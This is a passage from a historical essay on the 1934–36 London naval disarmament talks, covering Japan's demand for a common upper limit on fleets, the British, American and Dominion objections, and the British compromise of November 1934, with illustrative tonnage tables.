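Japanese officials disagreed in public about whether Japan wanted an equal fleet or only the right to one. In September 1934, before the London talks began, the foreign minister, Hirota, told Neville, the American chargé d'affaires in Tokyo, that Japan had no intention of building a navy equal to the British or American one. He suggested that no power should increase the total tonnage it had on 1 January 1937. This would have kept fleets at their actual sizes, and since the American and Japanese fleets stood near 10:7 in 1936, Japan would have kept about the 70 per cent that its navy had wanted since 1907. Hirota's freeze therefore differed from the common upper limit because it would have preserved an unequal balance of ships, though without writing a ratio into a treaty.

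Japanese officials gave differing accounts of whether Japan would build up to the common upper limit. In October 1934 Saito told American reporters that Japan would be satisfied to reach equality over a period of years, provided it was "a real, not a theoretic equality", according to a U.S. State Department telegram. A month later Matsudaira assured the British that Japan would never build up to the limit. The Evening Post's *Naval Strengths* (1935) reported that Nagano told the conference in December 1935 that no navy could afford to be less than any other. That comes close to a demand for equal ships. A treaty containing the common upper limit would not have bound Japan to any of these statements. It would have let Japan build up to the limit and left Tokyo to decide how far to go.

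### How low the ceiling would be

Japanese officials consistently asked for a low ceiling. In a December 1934 statement, the Foreign Office called for "the lowest possible" limit, and Ōsumi wanted one "as low as possible", partly to lighten the financial burden on the peoples of the world. When Saito delivered the notice ending the Washington treaty, he told the press that Japan was willing to "discard half her navy" if the other two powers accepted a common maximum. In his reply to Nagano on 15 January 1936, Davis said Japan hoped for a limit so low that it would have to make substantial reductions.

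None of these statements contains a tonnage, and neither does Davis's point-by-point reply to the proposal. Japan appears never to have put forward a figure. In October 1934 the Americans suggested a small committee of experts, but the Japanese refused to discuss details until the others accepted the principle of equality. The Americans answered that they could not discuss equality until they knew exactly what the word meant. The political correspondent of the London *News Chronicle* reported this exchange.

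Other delegations therefore had to guess at the level, and their guesses did not agree with Saito's offer. Sir James Parr, who spoke for New Zealand at the conference, calculated that the proposal would cut the British Empire's naval forces by about 40 per cent, to below Japan's present strength. The Press Association's *Impasse Reached* carried a similar British account, in which Japan wanted all navies cut to its own level or slightly below. Parr did not state his baseline. If he began with the Empire's full treaty allowance of 1,201,700 tons, a 40 per cent cut would leave about 721,000, roughly 5 per cent below Japan's allowance of 763,050. A limit of half Japan's allowance, about 382,000 tons, would have required Britain and the United States each to scrap more than two-thirds of their treaty tonnage.

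Some Americans thought that Japan wanted a refusal. *The Naval Talks*, a newspaper column Mallon wrote in Washington on 9 October 1934, predicted that Japan would pose as the leader of disarmament with a "grossly unacceptable" proposal. By 25 October the U.S. State Department had concluded from Japanese publicity that the delegates were preparing to walk out and blame the other powers. Japan's vagueness about the level of the common limit fits this suspicion, but its offer of deep cuts also made military sense. Japanese officers judged their security by the size of their fleet relative to the American one. Japan would have been better off with half its ships and an equally small American fleet than with all its ships and an American fleet two-thirds larger, and it would have saved money.

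### An illustration with capital ships

The example below is only an illustration, since Japan proposed a limit on total tonnage and gave no figures. It applies the proposal to capital ships alone, starting from the Washington ceilings of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, 1,365,000 in all. The first row takes Saito's offer to discard half the Japanese navy and applies it to Japan's 315,000 tons.

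| Common ceiling (tons) | Britain and the United States, each | Japan | Three-power total if all fill the ceiling | Change from the treaty total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157,500 | scrap 367,500 (70%) | scraps 157,500 (50%) | 472,500 | −892,500 |
| 315,000 | scrap 210,000 (40%) | no change | 945,000 | −420,000 |
| 420,000 | scrap 105,000 (20%) | may add 105,000 (33%) | 1,260,000 | −105,000 |
| 525,000 | no change | may add 210,000 (67%) | 1,575,000 | +210,000 |

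For any common limit between 315,000 and 525,000 tons, the tonnage the United States would scrap and the tonnage Japan could add total 210,000 tons, the difference between their treaty ceilings. The lower the limit, the more of that difference is closed by American and British scrapping rather than Japanese building. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told a Senate committee that the proposal would change 5-5-3 to "3-3-3 or 5-5-5", which correspond to limits of 315,000 and 525,000 tons.

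At a common limit of 315,000 tons, Britain and the United States would each give up the equivalent of six battleships of the maximum size, and Japan would give up nothing. This would be the cheapest outcome for Japan and the most one-sided. At 525,000 tons, the two larger navies would scrap nothing, but Japan would have to pay for six new battleships if it wanted an equal fleet as well as the right to one. The treaty would then permit more battleships than before, although all three governments said they wanted fewer. A limit of 455,000 tons would leave the three navies' combined battleship tonnage unchanged, and any higher limit would allow it to increase.

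These totals depend on Japan using its full allowance. If Matsudaira's assurance had held and Japan had stayed at 315,000 tons, a ceiling of 420,000 would have produced a total of 1,155,000 tons, and Britain and the United States would have made the whole reduction. Only a ceiling below 315,000 would have obliged Japan to scrap anything, and even then Britain and the United States would each have scrapped 210,000 tons more than Japan. Saito could therefore offer to discard half the Japanese navy while still asking for a large shift in Japan's favour.

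At the conference the United States proposed instead to reduce all the fleets by the same percentage, and Davis mentioned a cut of 20 per cent in his telegrams. Applied to capital ships, this cut would leave Britain and the United States with 420,000 tons each, the same as under a common upper limit of 420,000 tons. Japan would be allowed 252,000 tons instead of 420,000. The United States would give up the same tonnage in either case, so the disagreement was about the 168,000-ton difference in Japan's allowance.

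### The adjustment for vulnerability

Nagano's version of the proposal made one concession. According to Davis, the Japanese acknowledged that countries differed in vulnerability, responsibilities and needs, and offered "a small quantitative adjustment within the common upper limit" to allow for this. He did not give its size or explain whether a more exposed power could go slightly above the ceiling or a safer one would stay slightly below it.

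The adjustment was to be "small", which limited what it could have done. With a ceiling of 420,000 tons of capital ships, a 5 per cent adjustment would be 21,000 tons, less than one battleship of the maximum size. To restore the margin Britain and the United States held under the Washington treaty, the adjustment would have had to let them build two-thirds more than Japan. Japan had also denied in 1934 that it would accept a 5:4:4 ratio, which would have given Britain only a quarter more than Japan.

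The offer was also awkward for Japan's own position. Giving Britain 5 per cent more than the others would have set the limits at 105:100:100, which is a ratio. By offering any adjustment, the Japanese delegation accepted the British and American premise that different needs could justify different fleets, leaving only the size of the difference to settle. Neither side went on to argue about that. Britain and the United States held that equal fleets would not make the three powers equally secure, and a token adjustment did not meet that objection.

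### Offensive and defensive ships

The Foreign Office intended the qualitative half of the proposal to make it difficult for any power to attack another and easy for each to defend itself. It wanted the treaty to abolish or drastically reduce offensive arms and leave defensive arms "adequate". In the *Note Verbale* he delivered with the notice of December 1934, Saito asked for the "total abolition or the utmost limitation of aggressive war vessels".

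Contemporary reports name capital ships and aircraft carriers as the offensive ships. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934) relayed a report, which it thought reliable, that the delegates had instructions to seek the abolition or drastic reduction of both. Nagano had already presented a fuller list at the Geneva disarmament conference, which opened in 1932. According to Time's *Japanese Plan*, he asked for the abolition of aircraft carriers and of flying decks on capital ships, smaller maximum tonnages for every type of surface warship, and a maximum gun calibre of 14 inches instead of the Washington treaty's 16. He also proposed scrapping long-range submarines and keeping short-range ones for coast defence. By January 1936 Japan was not counting submarines as offensive, and the British complained about this.

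The treatment of submarines suggests that the categories followed Japan's war plan, in which submarines were to attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. The Americans would then fight the battle at the end of the voyage with battleships and carriers. Without those ships the United States could not have challenged Japan in the western Pacific or relieved the Philippines, while Japan could still have covered its home waters with cruisers, destroyers, submarines and land-based aircraft. Heavy cruisers, with their long range, also fitted the description of an offensive ship, but they were harder for Japan to give up because its own plan relied on them.

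A ban on offensive ship types would have improved Japan's position even if every other treaty limit had stayed the same. The next table shows the total tonnage that the treaties of 1922 and 1930 allowed each navy, with and without those types.

| Types abolished | United States (tons) | Britain and Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of United States | Japan as share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
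| None | 1,186,200 | 1,201,700 | 763,050 | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Capital ships and carriers | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% | 67.8% |
| Capital ships, carriers and heavy cruisers | 346,200 | 394,900 | 258,650 | 74.7% | 65.5% |

Abolishing capital ships and carriers would by itself have raised Japan's permitted tonnage to almost exactly 70 per cent of America's. The change in ships afloat would have been larger, because the United States had not yet built up to its limits in cruisers and destroyers. A common upper limit on the remaining types would then have made Japan's permitted tonnage equal to America's.

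The distance between bases would have mattered more as well. Smaller warships depend on nearby fuel and repairs more than battleships do, and the non-fortification clause kept the United States from improving its bases in Guam and the Philippines. The *Otago Daily Times* reported that the Japanese delegates had instructions to allow no discussion of fortresses and naval bases. When Simon asked about the clause in November 1934, Matsudaira replied, unofficially, that he thought Japan would favour keeping one like it. If he was right, Japan wanted an equal limit while keeping the freeze on bases that it had gained in 1922 in return for a smaller fleet.

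## Why Britain and the United States refused equal fleets

Britain and the United States objected to the common upper limit in principle, so Japan's failure to name a tonnage made little difference to their answer. Both accepted Japan's right to be as secure as they were, but denied that equal fleets would achieve this. According to *Naval Discussions*, in the National Library of New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, Sir John Simon told the House of Commons on 22 November 1934 that every great naval state had an "unquestioned right" to feel as secure as the others. He said their fleets could still differ in size because their responsibilities differed. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, took the same position when Japan gave notice five weeks later. In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), he said the London talks had revolved around whether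 disarmament could rest on "equality of armament" rather than "equality of security".

### Norman Davis's argument

The head of the American delegation set out this case most fully on 15 January 1936, in reply to Nagano's last defence of the proposal. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, telegraphed his text to Washington before the meeting. His argument had six steps:

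1. All the delegations agreed that a treaty should leave the powers equally secure.
2. Equal security can only mean that each power has the stronger defence in its own waters.
3. The strength of that defence depends only partly on ships. It also depends on land and air forces, fortifications, distance from other powers, the length of sea communications, the shape of the coast, the importance and distance of outlying possessions, and the extent of a power's responsibilities.
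4. The powers differ in these respects, and nature has given some of them a stronger defensive position than others.
5. A well-placed power with a fleet as large as its rivals' would have far more than it needed for defence, and would be superior to them.
6. Powers that are to be equally secure must therefore have unequal fleets.

Davis objected that an equal limit was itself a ratio. If so, Japan had to show that 1:1:1 suited the three powers' needs better than 5:5:3, and Davis said that nobody had been able to show this.

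The argument supports some inequality between fleets, but not a particular ratio. Davis said that the existing ratios had produced equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible", and President Roosevelt had written in 1934 that the treaty limits reflected the powers' "comparative defensive needs". Neither offered a calculation. Japan's 60 per cent ratio in capital ships came from a bargain in 1922.

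The American planners' rule that a fleet loses 10 per cent of its strength for every 1,000 nautical miles from base provides a rough check on the second step, about superiority in home waters. The table applies the rule to both navies, assuming that each would have to fight 3,000 miles from its base to reach the other's waters. The full American fleet counts as 100.

| Fleets and deployment | In Japanese waters (American v Japanese strength) | In American waters (American v Japanese strength) |
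|---|---|---|
| 5:3, whole American fleet in the Pacific | 70 v 60 | 100 v 42 |
| 5:3, one-fifth of the American fleet in the Atlantic | 56 v 60 | 80 v 42 |
| Equal fleets, whole American fleet in the Pacific | 70 v 100 | 100 v 70 |
| Equal fleets, one-fifth of the American fleet in the Atlantic | 56 v 100 | 80 v 70 |
| Equal fleets, two-fifths of the American fleet in the Atlantic | 42 v 100 | 60 v 70 |

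If the United States could bring its whole fleet to the Pacific, equal fleets would pass Davis's test because each navy would be stronger in its own waters, while the 5:3 ratio would fail it because the Americans would be stronger even off Japan. But if the United States had to keep more than a seventh of its fleet elsewhere, such as in the Atlantic, Japan would be stronger in its own waters at 5:3. If more than 30 per cent were elsewhere, equal fleets would make Japan stronger even in American waters.

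The American case depended less on distance than on commitments. The United States had two ocean coasts to defend, but the Panama Canal let it move its fleet between them, and both navies' war plans assumed that the fleet would fight in the Pacific. The United States also owned the Philippines, which lay in the waters where Japan expected to defend itself, and the two navies could not both be superior there. Davis counted outlying possessions among a power's defensive needs, and so treated the defence of the Philippines as part of American security. Japanese planners saw an American fleet strong enough to hold the islands as a threat to Japan.

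### Britain's worldwide duties

Britain had a stronger case for saying that it could not keep its whole fleet in one place. Monsell told the conference that the number of fighting ships meant little unless it also considered how remote a navy's bases were, where its supplies came from and how vulnerable its communications were. He said a power with duties all over the world had to protect its sea routes, and so needed more ships than one that could keep its whole fleet at or near home. The United Press Association reported that he also rejected the theory that naval needs were "purely relative". He meant that Japan could not simply compare its fleet with the whole British fleet, because Britain could not leave its other territories undefended and send every ship to the Far East.

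Britain had been short of ships for this task since before the First World War. Hall describes a system in which the navy controlled the four sea routes out of Europe (the Channel, the North Sea, the Strait of Gibraltar and the Suez Canal), which was enough as long as no strong navy existed elsewhere. As the German fleet grew, Britain withdrew even its small cruiser squadron from the West Indies. From 1902, its alliance with Japan had relieved it of the need to compete in the Far East, and after the battle of Jutland in 1916 the cabinet even considered asking Japan for battleships. When the alliance ended, Britain lost this help and had to treat Japan as a possible enemy.

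The 1930 treaty left Britain with fifteen capital ships and Japan with nine, so Britain could keep six in Europe and still match Japan in the Far East. Under equal limits, if Japan built up to its allowance, every ship Britain kept in the Atlantic or the Mediterranean would put it one ship further behind Japan in the Far East. This argument applies at any common tonnage and does not depend on how effective a fleet is far from its base.

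Monsell also objected that a limit covering every country might encourage even states with limited resources and few responsibilities to build up to it. The proposal could then have increased building by the smaller navies, although all the governments claimed to want less.

### The Dominions' objections

The delegates of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Commonwealth, spoke separately at the conference, as did India's. Papers Past's *Naval Powers* reports that J. G. McLaren, for Australia, saw no analogy between Japan's needs and the Empire's. He would not accept an arrangement under which the Empire had wider responsibilities than Japan but was entitled only to similar forces. The delegates of Canada, South Africa and India also opposed Japan's plan.

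Sir James Parr of New Zealand said that his country's small forces were part of the British navy, on which it was "absolutely dependent" for its security. He warned that the 40 per cent cut he expected in the Empire's forces would drastically reduce the fifty cruisers that the treaties allowed the Empire and leave Britain's protection of New Zealand "almost negligible". Admiral Nagano had said on 2 December that Japan wanted an agreement that would give every country an adequate national defence, and Parr argued that a common upper limit would not do this.

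The loss of cruisers was less certain than Parr suggested, because Japan wanted to let each navy divide its total among types of ship as it chose. Britain could have kept all 339,000 tons of cruisers that the 1930 treaty allowed the Commonwealth. But a 40 per cent cut in its overall allowance would then have left about 382,000 tons for battleships, carriers, destroyers and submarines, less than half of what the treaties permitted. Britain would have had to choose between guarding the trade routes and keeping a battle fleet that could face Japan's, and New Zealand relied on both.

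Hall notes that Australia and New Zealand feared Japanese expansion during the First World War, even though Japan was then Britain's ally. The Dominions were far from Britain and relied on its navy, so they would have resisted any large cut in it, but their distrust of Japan, the nearest naval power, made them resist more strongly.

J. W. Dulanty, the delegate of the Irish Free State, took no position on the merits, but his remark that his country had a theoretical right to build up to the limit raised the question of what counted as a "power". Seven Commonwealth delegations had spoken or taken a position, and seven separate ceilings would have made an equal limit with Japan meaningless. The Americans had foreseen this problem, and their delegation had instructions to count the whole Commonwealth's fleet as one and to reject separate quotas for the Dominions.

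### Offensive and defensive ships

Davis also rejected the second half of the Japanese proposal, the abolition or drastic reduction of offensive ships. He said that no case "whatever" could be made for distinguishing offensive warships from defensive ones, because everything depended on how a navy used them. A battleship can escort an invasion or help to repel one. Japan's distinction was also hard to defend in the case of submarines, which it had left off its list of offensive ships. Few ships posed a greater offensive threat to Britain, which depended on seaborne trade. German submarines had attacked Allied merchant shipping in the First World War and, in Hall's words, brought the Allies "within measurable distance of defeat".

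Each delegation tended to defend the types of ship that its own strategy needed. The United Press Association reported in December 1935 that the Japanese position clashed with the British over cruisers, with the Americans over capital ships and with both over submarines. A rule based on ship types would have determined which navy's war plan remained workable.

Davis overstated his case, because ships differ in range, which can be measured. Nagano had used range to classify submarines in 1932. A short-range submarine is poorly suited to attacking a country across an ocean, whatever its owner intends. But a limit on range would have favored Japan, because American warships had to cross the Pacific to defend the Philippines, while Japanese ships could defend Japan from nearby ports. The dispute over types of ship therefore came back to which waters each navy had to defend.

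Davis accepted that some types of ship should be given up before others if the world became peaceful enough for large navies to be unnecessary. He said the natural first step would be to stop building the most expensive types, which were mostly the ships Japan called offensive. But his reason was their cost, and he thought the world situation did not yet justify this step.

### Roosevelt's proportional cut

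The United States had its own plan for smaller fleets, which Roosevelt set out in a letter to Davis on 5 October 1934, before the first talks with the Japanese. Davis read the letter aloud at the opening of the conference fourteen months later, and the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)* gives the full text. Davis was to propose cutting total tonnage to 20 per cent below the treaty level. If Britain and Japan would not agree, he was to ask for a cut of 15, 10 or 5 per cent. He was to seek an unchanged extension of the existing treaties only if all else failed.

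Every navy would have lost the same percentage, so the permitted ratios would not have changed. But actual fleets would not have shrunk equally, because the United States had not built up to its limits. Davis told the conference that the country would not reach its 1936 treaty strength until 1942. The estimates in the table are based on the 10:7 balance of actual fleets in 1936 and assume that Japan was exactly at its ceiling, which puts the American fleet at about 1,090,000 tons. They leave out ships under construction.

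| Cut in treaty tonnage | American allowance (tons) | Japanese allowance (tons) | Existing ships the United States would scrap (tons) | Existing ships Japan would scrap (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,127,000 | 725,000 | 0 | 38,000 |
| 10% | 1,068,000 | 687,000 | 22,000 | 76,000 |
| 15% | 1,008,000 | 649,000 | 82,000 | 114,000 |
| 20% | 949,000 | 610,000 | 141,000 | 153,000 |

On these assumptions Japan would have scrapped more tonnage than the United States at every level, although it had the smaller fleet. Its fleet would have fallen from 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength towards the 64 per cent that the treaties permitted. The United States would have given up mostly ships that it was entitled to build but had not built. The estimate is crude, but it suggests why an offer that looked even-handed on paper did not appeal to a navy concerned with the balance of ships afloat.

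During the conference, United Press claimed Nagano had told the Americans that Japan had to reject a 20 per cent cut because its people feared an American attack. Davis officially denied the report and told Washington that the Japanese delegation would do the same.

Roosevelt had also written that he could not approve a treaty calling for larger navies. By the time Davis read this out, the President had approved less strict instructions. Britain wanted more tonnage, and the instructions let Davis agree to a total increase of up to about 75,000 tons if necessary to save the limits on fleet size. The cut was still the official American aim, but Washington no longer expected to get it.

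### The limits on what Davis could accept

*The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation* contains the memorandum of instructions that Hull sent to Davis before the conference. Hull wrote in his covering letter that he did not want to tie the delegation to hard and fast rules, but the memorandum left almost no room for negotiation on Japan. The United States remained "unalterably opposed" to a common upper limit, and "in no case" could it accept a treaty that actually permitted Japan to reach or approach parity, or to increase its present ratio. Davis could discuss small adjustments between types of ship, but he had to ask Washington before committing himself.

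The memorandum was stricter than the security argument required, since that argument was against equal fleets and could have allowed a Japanese share of 65 or 70 per cent. In January 1936 Davis told the conference that the United States had been willing to consider any evidence that the present strengths were unfair, but his instructions would have stopped him from agreeing to a higher overall ratio even if Japan had produced such evidence.

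The wording also ruled out a compromise that Japanese officials had hinted at, in which Japan would have an equal right to build but would not use it. Hull judged a treaty by what it permitted, so a Japanese promise to stay below the limit made no difference. The United States would accept the non-fortification clause on bases only in a new treaty that preserved the existing ratio with Japan. The delegates had to ask for instructions on any other arrangement, so Japan could not count on keeping the freeze on fortifications if it won a larger fleet.

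Congress would probably have rejected a softer position. In November 1934 Carl Vinson, who chaired the House committee on naval affairs and had sponsored the Vinson-Trammell Act, said that America would never accept a narrowing of the 5:3 ratio. According to Papers Past's *America and Japan*, he promised that if Tokyo wrecked the treaty he would press for enough money to build five ships for every three that Japan laid down.

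Davis made the same point more politely on 6 December, at a lunch that American correspondents gave him in London. He said the fundamental issue was whether to keep or upset the equilibrium of the Washington treaties, and that abandoning it would lead to insecurity, suspicion and "costly competition". Time reported that the correspondents took this phrase as a threat to outbuild Japan. Japanese Foreign Office spokesman Eiji Amau replied that the speech contained nothing new and that no Japanese government could last a day if it compromised on ending the treaty.

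Britain and the United States could credibly threaten to outbuild Japan, so refusing equal fleets seemed to carry little risk. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, American and British leaders were convinced they could beat Japan in an arms race. In December 1934 Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, guessed that Japan would never invite such a race and would seek a compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits. Japan left the conference in January 1936 without offering a compromise.

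### Japan's replies

Japanese officials had three answers to the argument about security, the first being that Japan was itself vulnerable. Ambassador Saito said in Philadelphia in November 1934 that people often credited Japan with equal defence in its home waters under the present ratio. He said they assumed that the American navy would fight in the western Pacific, but never that the Japanese navy would fight in the eastern Pacific. The Press Association report of his speech gives no figures, but the American rule about distance supports his point. At 5:3 the United States could hope to win near Japan, but Japan could not hope to win near the United States.

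Other Japanese statements weakened the case for equality. Admiral Suetsugu, a leader of the Fleet Faction, reportedly wrote in the *Osaka Mainichi* that Japan was easy to defend and that no invader could effectively blockade it. When Jones asked the navy minister, Ōsumi, why Japan then needed a fleet as big as America's, Ōsumi said that newspapers were liable to misquote people and declined to comment. In the same interview he called the minimum of defence "something absolute". If so, Japan needed a fixed number of ships, and the size of the American fleet could not by itself justify a demand for equality.

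Japan's second answer concerned prestige. Its Foreign Office said in December 1934 that an inferior ratio damaged the country's standing and would be a source of "permanent and profound discontent" among its people, according to the United Press Association. Arguments about coastlines and bases could not answer this complaint, and British ministers took it seriously enough to change the form of their proposals. In July 1935 Monsell told the House of Commons that Britain had to drop the principle of ratios because some countries found it wounding to their national pride. The Ashburton Guardian's *The Naval Problem* (1935) reports that Britain would instead ask each power what navy it proposed to have by about 1942. This would have removed the openly inferior ratio without giving Japan an equal fleet.

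Saito's third answer was that, despite the talk of security, nobody in Britain or the United States really feared for their own safety if Japan had an equal navy. He said they feared what Japan might then do in China and elsewhere in the Far East, and treated Japan as "a spoiled child who may run amok at any moment".

### Geography and distrust

Saito was largely right about the United States. Grew based his case for the ratio on American interests in the Far East rather than on the defence of the American coast. He wrote that the United States could either withdraw gradually from the region or insist on its treaty rights and trade there, and that Japan would listen to American diplomats only if they had a strong navy behind them. He wanted the United States to maintain the ratio "regardless of cost". He also thought the Japanese army and navy were capable of overriding their own government,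 as the army had done in Manchuria.

In his January statement, Davis also said that a change as large as the common upper limit would be very hard to agree on even in normal times and with more mutual confidence. Given the situation in the Far East, Europe and Africa, he considered it impossible, "quite aside from the question of principle". He said the United States would not accept less relative security without better assurance that the change would promote peace.

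This fear had some basis. Japan had promised at Washington to respect China's territory, then seized Manchuria. A week after Japan walked out of the conference, Admiral Takahashi, who commanded its combined fleet, said that unless America changed its naval policy, Japan would have to extend its fleet's radius to New Guinea, Celebes and Borneo. According to Papers Past's *Naval Policies*, he also predicted that trade with Manchuria would soon reach its limit and force Japan to expand southwards. The speech came too late to influence the refusal, but it described much the kind of expansion that Australia and New Zealand feared.

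Distrust of Japan after Manchuria helps to explain why the American position hardened. In 1930 the United States agreed to give Japan nearly 70 per cent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines taken together. Five years later, although the geography of the Pacific had not changed, Hull would not consider any increase in the overall ratio. Distrust after Manchuria cannot explain the ratio itself, which was nine years older, or the American resistance to a 65 per cent share at Geneva in 1927.

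Geography was a stronger argument for Britain, whose fleet had to cover Europe and the Far East whatever government ruled in Tokyo. Yet Britain's argument also depended on seeing Japan as a possible enemy, since Britain had felt little need to match the Japanese fleet while the two countries were allies. If wider duties required a larger fleet, Britain should also have had a larger one than the United States. But Hull's memorandum treated parity between Britain and the United States as "settled once and for all", and neither government expected the other to use its ships against it.

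The conference was poorly suited to dealing with distrust. The American delegates had to ask Washington for instructions if Japan raised political questions, and they were to rule out any agreement with Britain on political cooperation. Hull also told them to avoid a "fruitless debate" with the Japanese about general principles. The delegates therefore spent their time on tonnage, although much of the American objection was to what Japan might do in China with an equal fleet.

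## The compromises of 1934 and Japan's notice to leave

Britain and the United States both rejected equal fleets, but they disagreed about how to deal with Japan. The Americans wanted to stand by the existing ratios and leave Japan to take the blame for ending them. From October to December 1934 the British looked for terms that Japan might accept. Their "middle course" plan offered to recognise Japan's equal status in words, with building programmes that would leave the relative strengths of the fleets much as they were.

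The talks were meant to prepare for the conference due in 1935. The delegations met in pairs, so each government relied on the other two for news of meetings it had not attended. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations (Davis)*, Davis told Hull in October that three-way meetings would be better if Japan meant to challenge the ratios, but that he would not press for them. Yamamoto had said publicly that he would need fresh instructions, and Davis thought that pressing him would make the Japanese suspicious.

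### How the British arrived at their plan

The middle course began as a compromise inside the British government. According to Hall, who worked from the cabinet papers, the Treasury wanted an understanding with Japan, while the Admiralty wanted to build up the navy against it. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, argued that Britain could not afford to arm against Germany and Japan together. He said a British deterrent in the Far East would not be ready until 1938, and Japan could build enough to cancel it by 1939. He wanted a non-aggression pact instead. The Foreign Office objected that a pact would offend the United States and China, and that Japan would probably not agree to guarantees for China.

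Simon, the foreign secretary, suggested a compromise. Britain would concede Japan "equality of status", a phrase diplomats had already tried with Germany to little effect. Japan would then make a "voluntary" declaration of the limits it would accept for its fleet, unilateral in form but negotiated beforehand between the governments. Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's chief naval negotiator, took up the idea enthusiastically, having used similar declarations in 1930–31 when he tried to settle a dispute between France and Italy over parity.

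Craigie thought the device could work only if Japan's naval policy was being decided by moderates, meaning people who wanted a higher ratio purely for prestige, because no formula would satisfy men who wanted the ships themselves. Nobody in London knew whether moderates were in control, and the signs conflicted. Captain Shimomura of the Japanese naval staff had told the American naval attaché in the summer that Japan might be content with its existing total tonnage, with some adjustments, if the others conceded its right to build what it thought necessary. He had also said that no delegate who signed a treaty with the present ratio could go home to live in Japan. In June, according to a report that reached Washington, every Japanese naval officer of captain's rank or above had signed a petition for ending the Washington treaty.

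### The offer of 7 November

British ministers agreed the outline of a compromise on 16 October, before the talks with Japan opened. They confirmed it on 29 October, after the Japanese had asked for a common upper limit and the Americans had refused any change in the ratios. The plan would recognise the equal status of all the parties, limit the size and guns of new ships, and have each power declare its own building programme. Japan's programme would have to be broadly compatible with the existing ratio. The ministers were even willing to accept the common upper limit as a symbol, if the programmes kept Japan well below it. In capital ships, for example, a common limit of 525,000 tons would have entitled Japan to fifteen of the largest battleships, but its programme would have kept it near the nine it had.

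The sources differ on whether the programmes would be binding. In October the ministers spoke of "voluntary" declarations, but Simon described a stricter version to Davis on 6 November. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the preamble of a new treaty would acknowledge that the powers had inherently equal sovereign rights, and the treaty would set a maximum programme for each power at the existing levels. A preamble does not normally limit anyone, so the treaty would have acknowledged equal rights while imposing unequal limits. The word "voluntary" seems to have described how Japan would present its limit to its own public, not a right to exceed it later.

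Simon put the proposals to the Japanese on 7 November. Sir Robert Clive, the British ambassador in Tokyo, meanwhile asked whether Japan would consider a non-aggression pact in return for a naval agreement. The pact had little chance. Hirota, the Japanese foreign minister, had raised the idea himself, but he was friendly and vague when Clive followed it up in September, and Clive concluded that Hirota wanted a pact only after the naval talks had failed. Simon told the Japanese that Britain could not sign without the United States, and asked whether Japan would give full assurances about China's independence and equal access to its trade. The State Department instructed Davis to show no particular interest and said that any such pact should include China and define aggression.

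The British handled the offer badly in public. The *Daily Herald* printed it the day Simon made it. Three days later an official statement denied that the British had advanced "specific and concrete proposals" (reproduced in Papers Past's *No Specific Proposals by Britain*). The denial was defensible only because Simon had offered a formula without tonnages. Craigie had told Davis about the formula on 8 November but denied any discussion of rearranging the categories of ship. When the newspapers described British suggestions for limiting types of ship, Hull assumed Craigie had deliberately hidden them.

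On 12 November *The Times* published an interview with Roosevelt that amounted to a warning not to give up American cooperation for an agreement with Japan. The Foreign Office and the newspaper had hastily softened some passages before it appeared. In a statement printed in Papers Past's *Britain and Japan*, the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, responded that the British had kept the Americans informed throughout and that there was no secret activity with Japan.

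### Davis and Hull

Davis and Hull disagreed about the British plan. After the British explained it more fully on 14 November, Davis recommended that the United States go along with it. He expected Japan to reject any terms that met Britain's requirements, and he thought the British would then adopt the American position of their own accord. Hull feared that Britain and Japan would reach an agreement. He wrote that Japan would present it across the Far East as a sign that its old partnership with Britain had resumed, which would leave the United States isolated. He wanted Britain to openly join the United States in supporting the existing ratios, and then to end the talks on the ground that Japan was leaving the treaty.

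The Americans had another reason to dislike individually negotiated programmes. In June the British had surprised them by asking for seventy cruisers, twenty more than the Empire was then allowed. Hall points out that accepting a British increase would have made it harder for the Americans to refuse a Japanese one. Since they expected to win a building race, they also had less to gain from a weaker treaty than Britain did.

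Davis was right about Japan. On 19 November Matsudaira told Simon that his government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". Two days later he said that Japan was willing to negotiate on the freeze on Pacific bases and the advance notice of new ships, but would not agree by treaty to keep a smaller navy than Britain or the United States. The British had hoped that Japan objected mainly to the wording of the ratio, but this answer showed that it also objected to being bound by one.

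### The meeting of 23 November

The British and American delegations met in the prime minister's room at the House of Commons on 23 November to decide what to do next. The minutes published by the U.S. State Department give each side's reasoning in unusual detail, but the American delegation's secretary, Field, apparently wrote them without the British agreeing to the text.

Simon began by reporting that, according to Matsudaira, Japan still wanted a common upper limit and would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance". Matsudaira was sure Japan would never build up to such a limit, and said it would make a tremendous difference in Japan if the others accepted the principle. But he did not think his government could accept building programmes fixed by contract, and he had not said whether Japan might declare a programme without a contractual promise.

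These statements brought the two sides close, but neither could easily concede the remaining point. If Japan did not intend to build up to the limit, promising not to would not have reduced the fleet it planned. But the promise would have restored the inferior ratio under another name, and the Japanese navy wanted to end that obligation. Without a promise, Britain and the United States would have had to rely on Matsudaira's judgement of what later Japanese governments would do.

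In mid-October, after Yamamoto had announced in America that Japan intended to end the Washington treaty, Matsudaira told Simon not to take this too literally, because the question would arise only if the talks failed. But on 29 October he told the Americans that Japan would definitely end the treaty before the end of the year. The American naval attaché in Tokyo had reported in early September that Japan had already decided to do so. Matsudaira may have been sincere, but he did not control the policy he was describing.

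He could offer more on political questions. He brought a message from Hirota that Japan would continue the four-power pact of 1921, which had replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Simon wanted Japan to promise not to leave the pact while a new naval treaty lasted, and he wanted the pact to protect the Dutch East Indies. Matsudaira thought the message covered both points.

Davis then explained why Hull's department opposed further bargaining. Notice to end the treaty would take effect only after two years, so the other powers had time. If they went on negotiating as though nothing had happened, Japan would conclude that they accepted its decision. If the Japanese delegates went home with any concession, the militarists would have got rid of a treaty they disliked and won a diplomatic victory. If the delegates went home "with nothing in their pockets", Japan might later return to the table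 on different terms.

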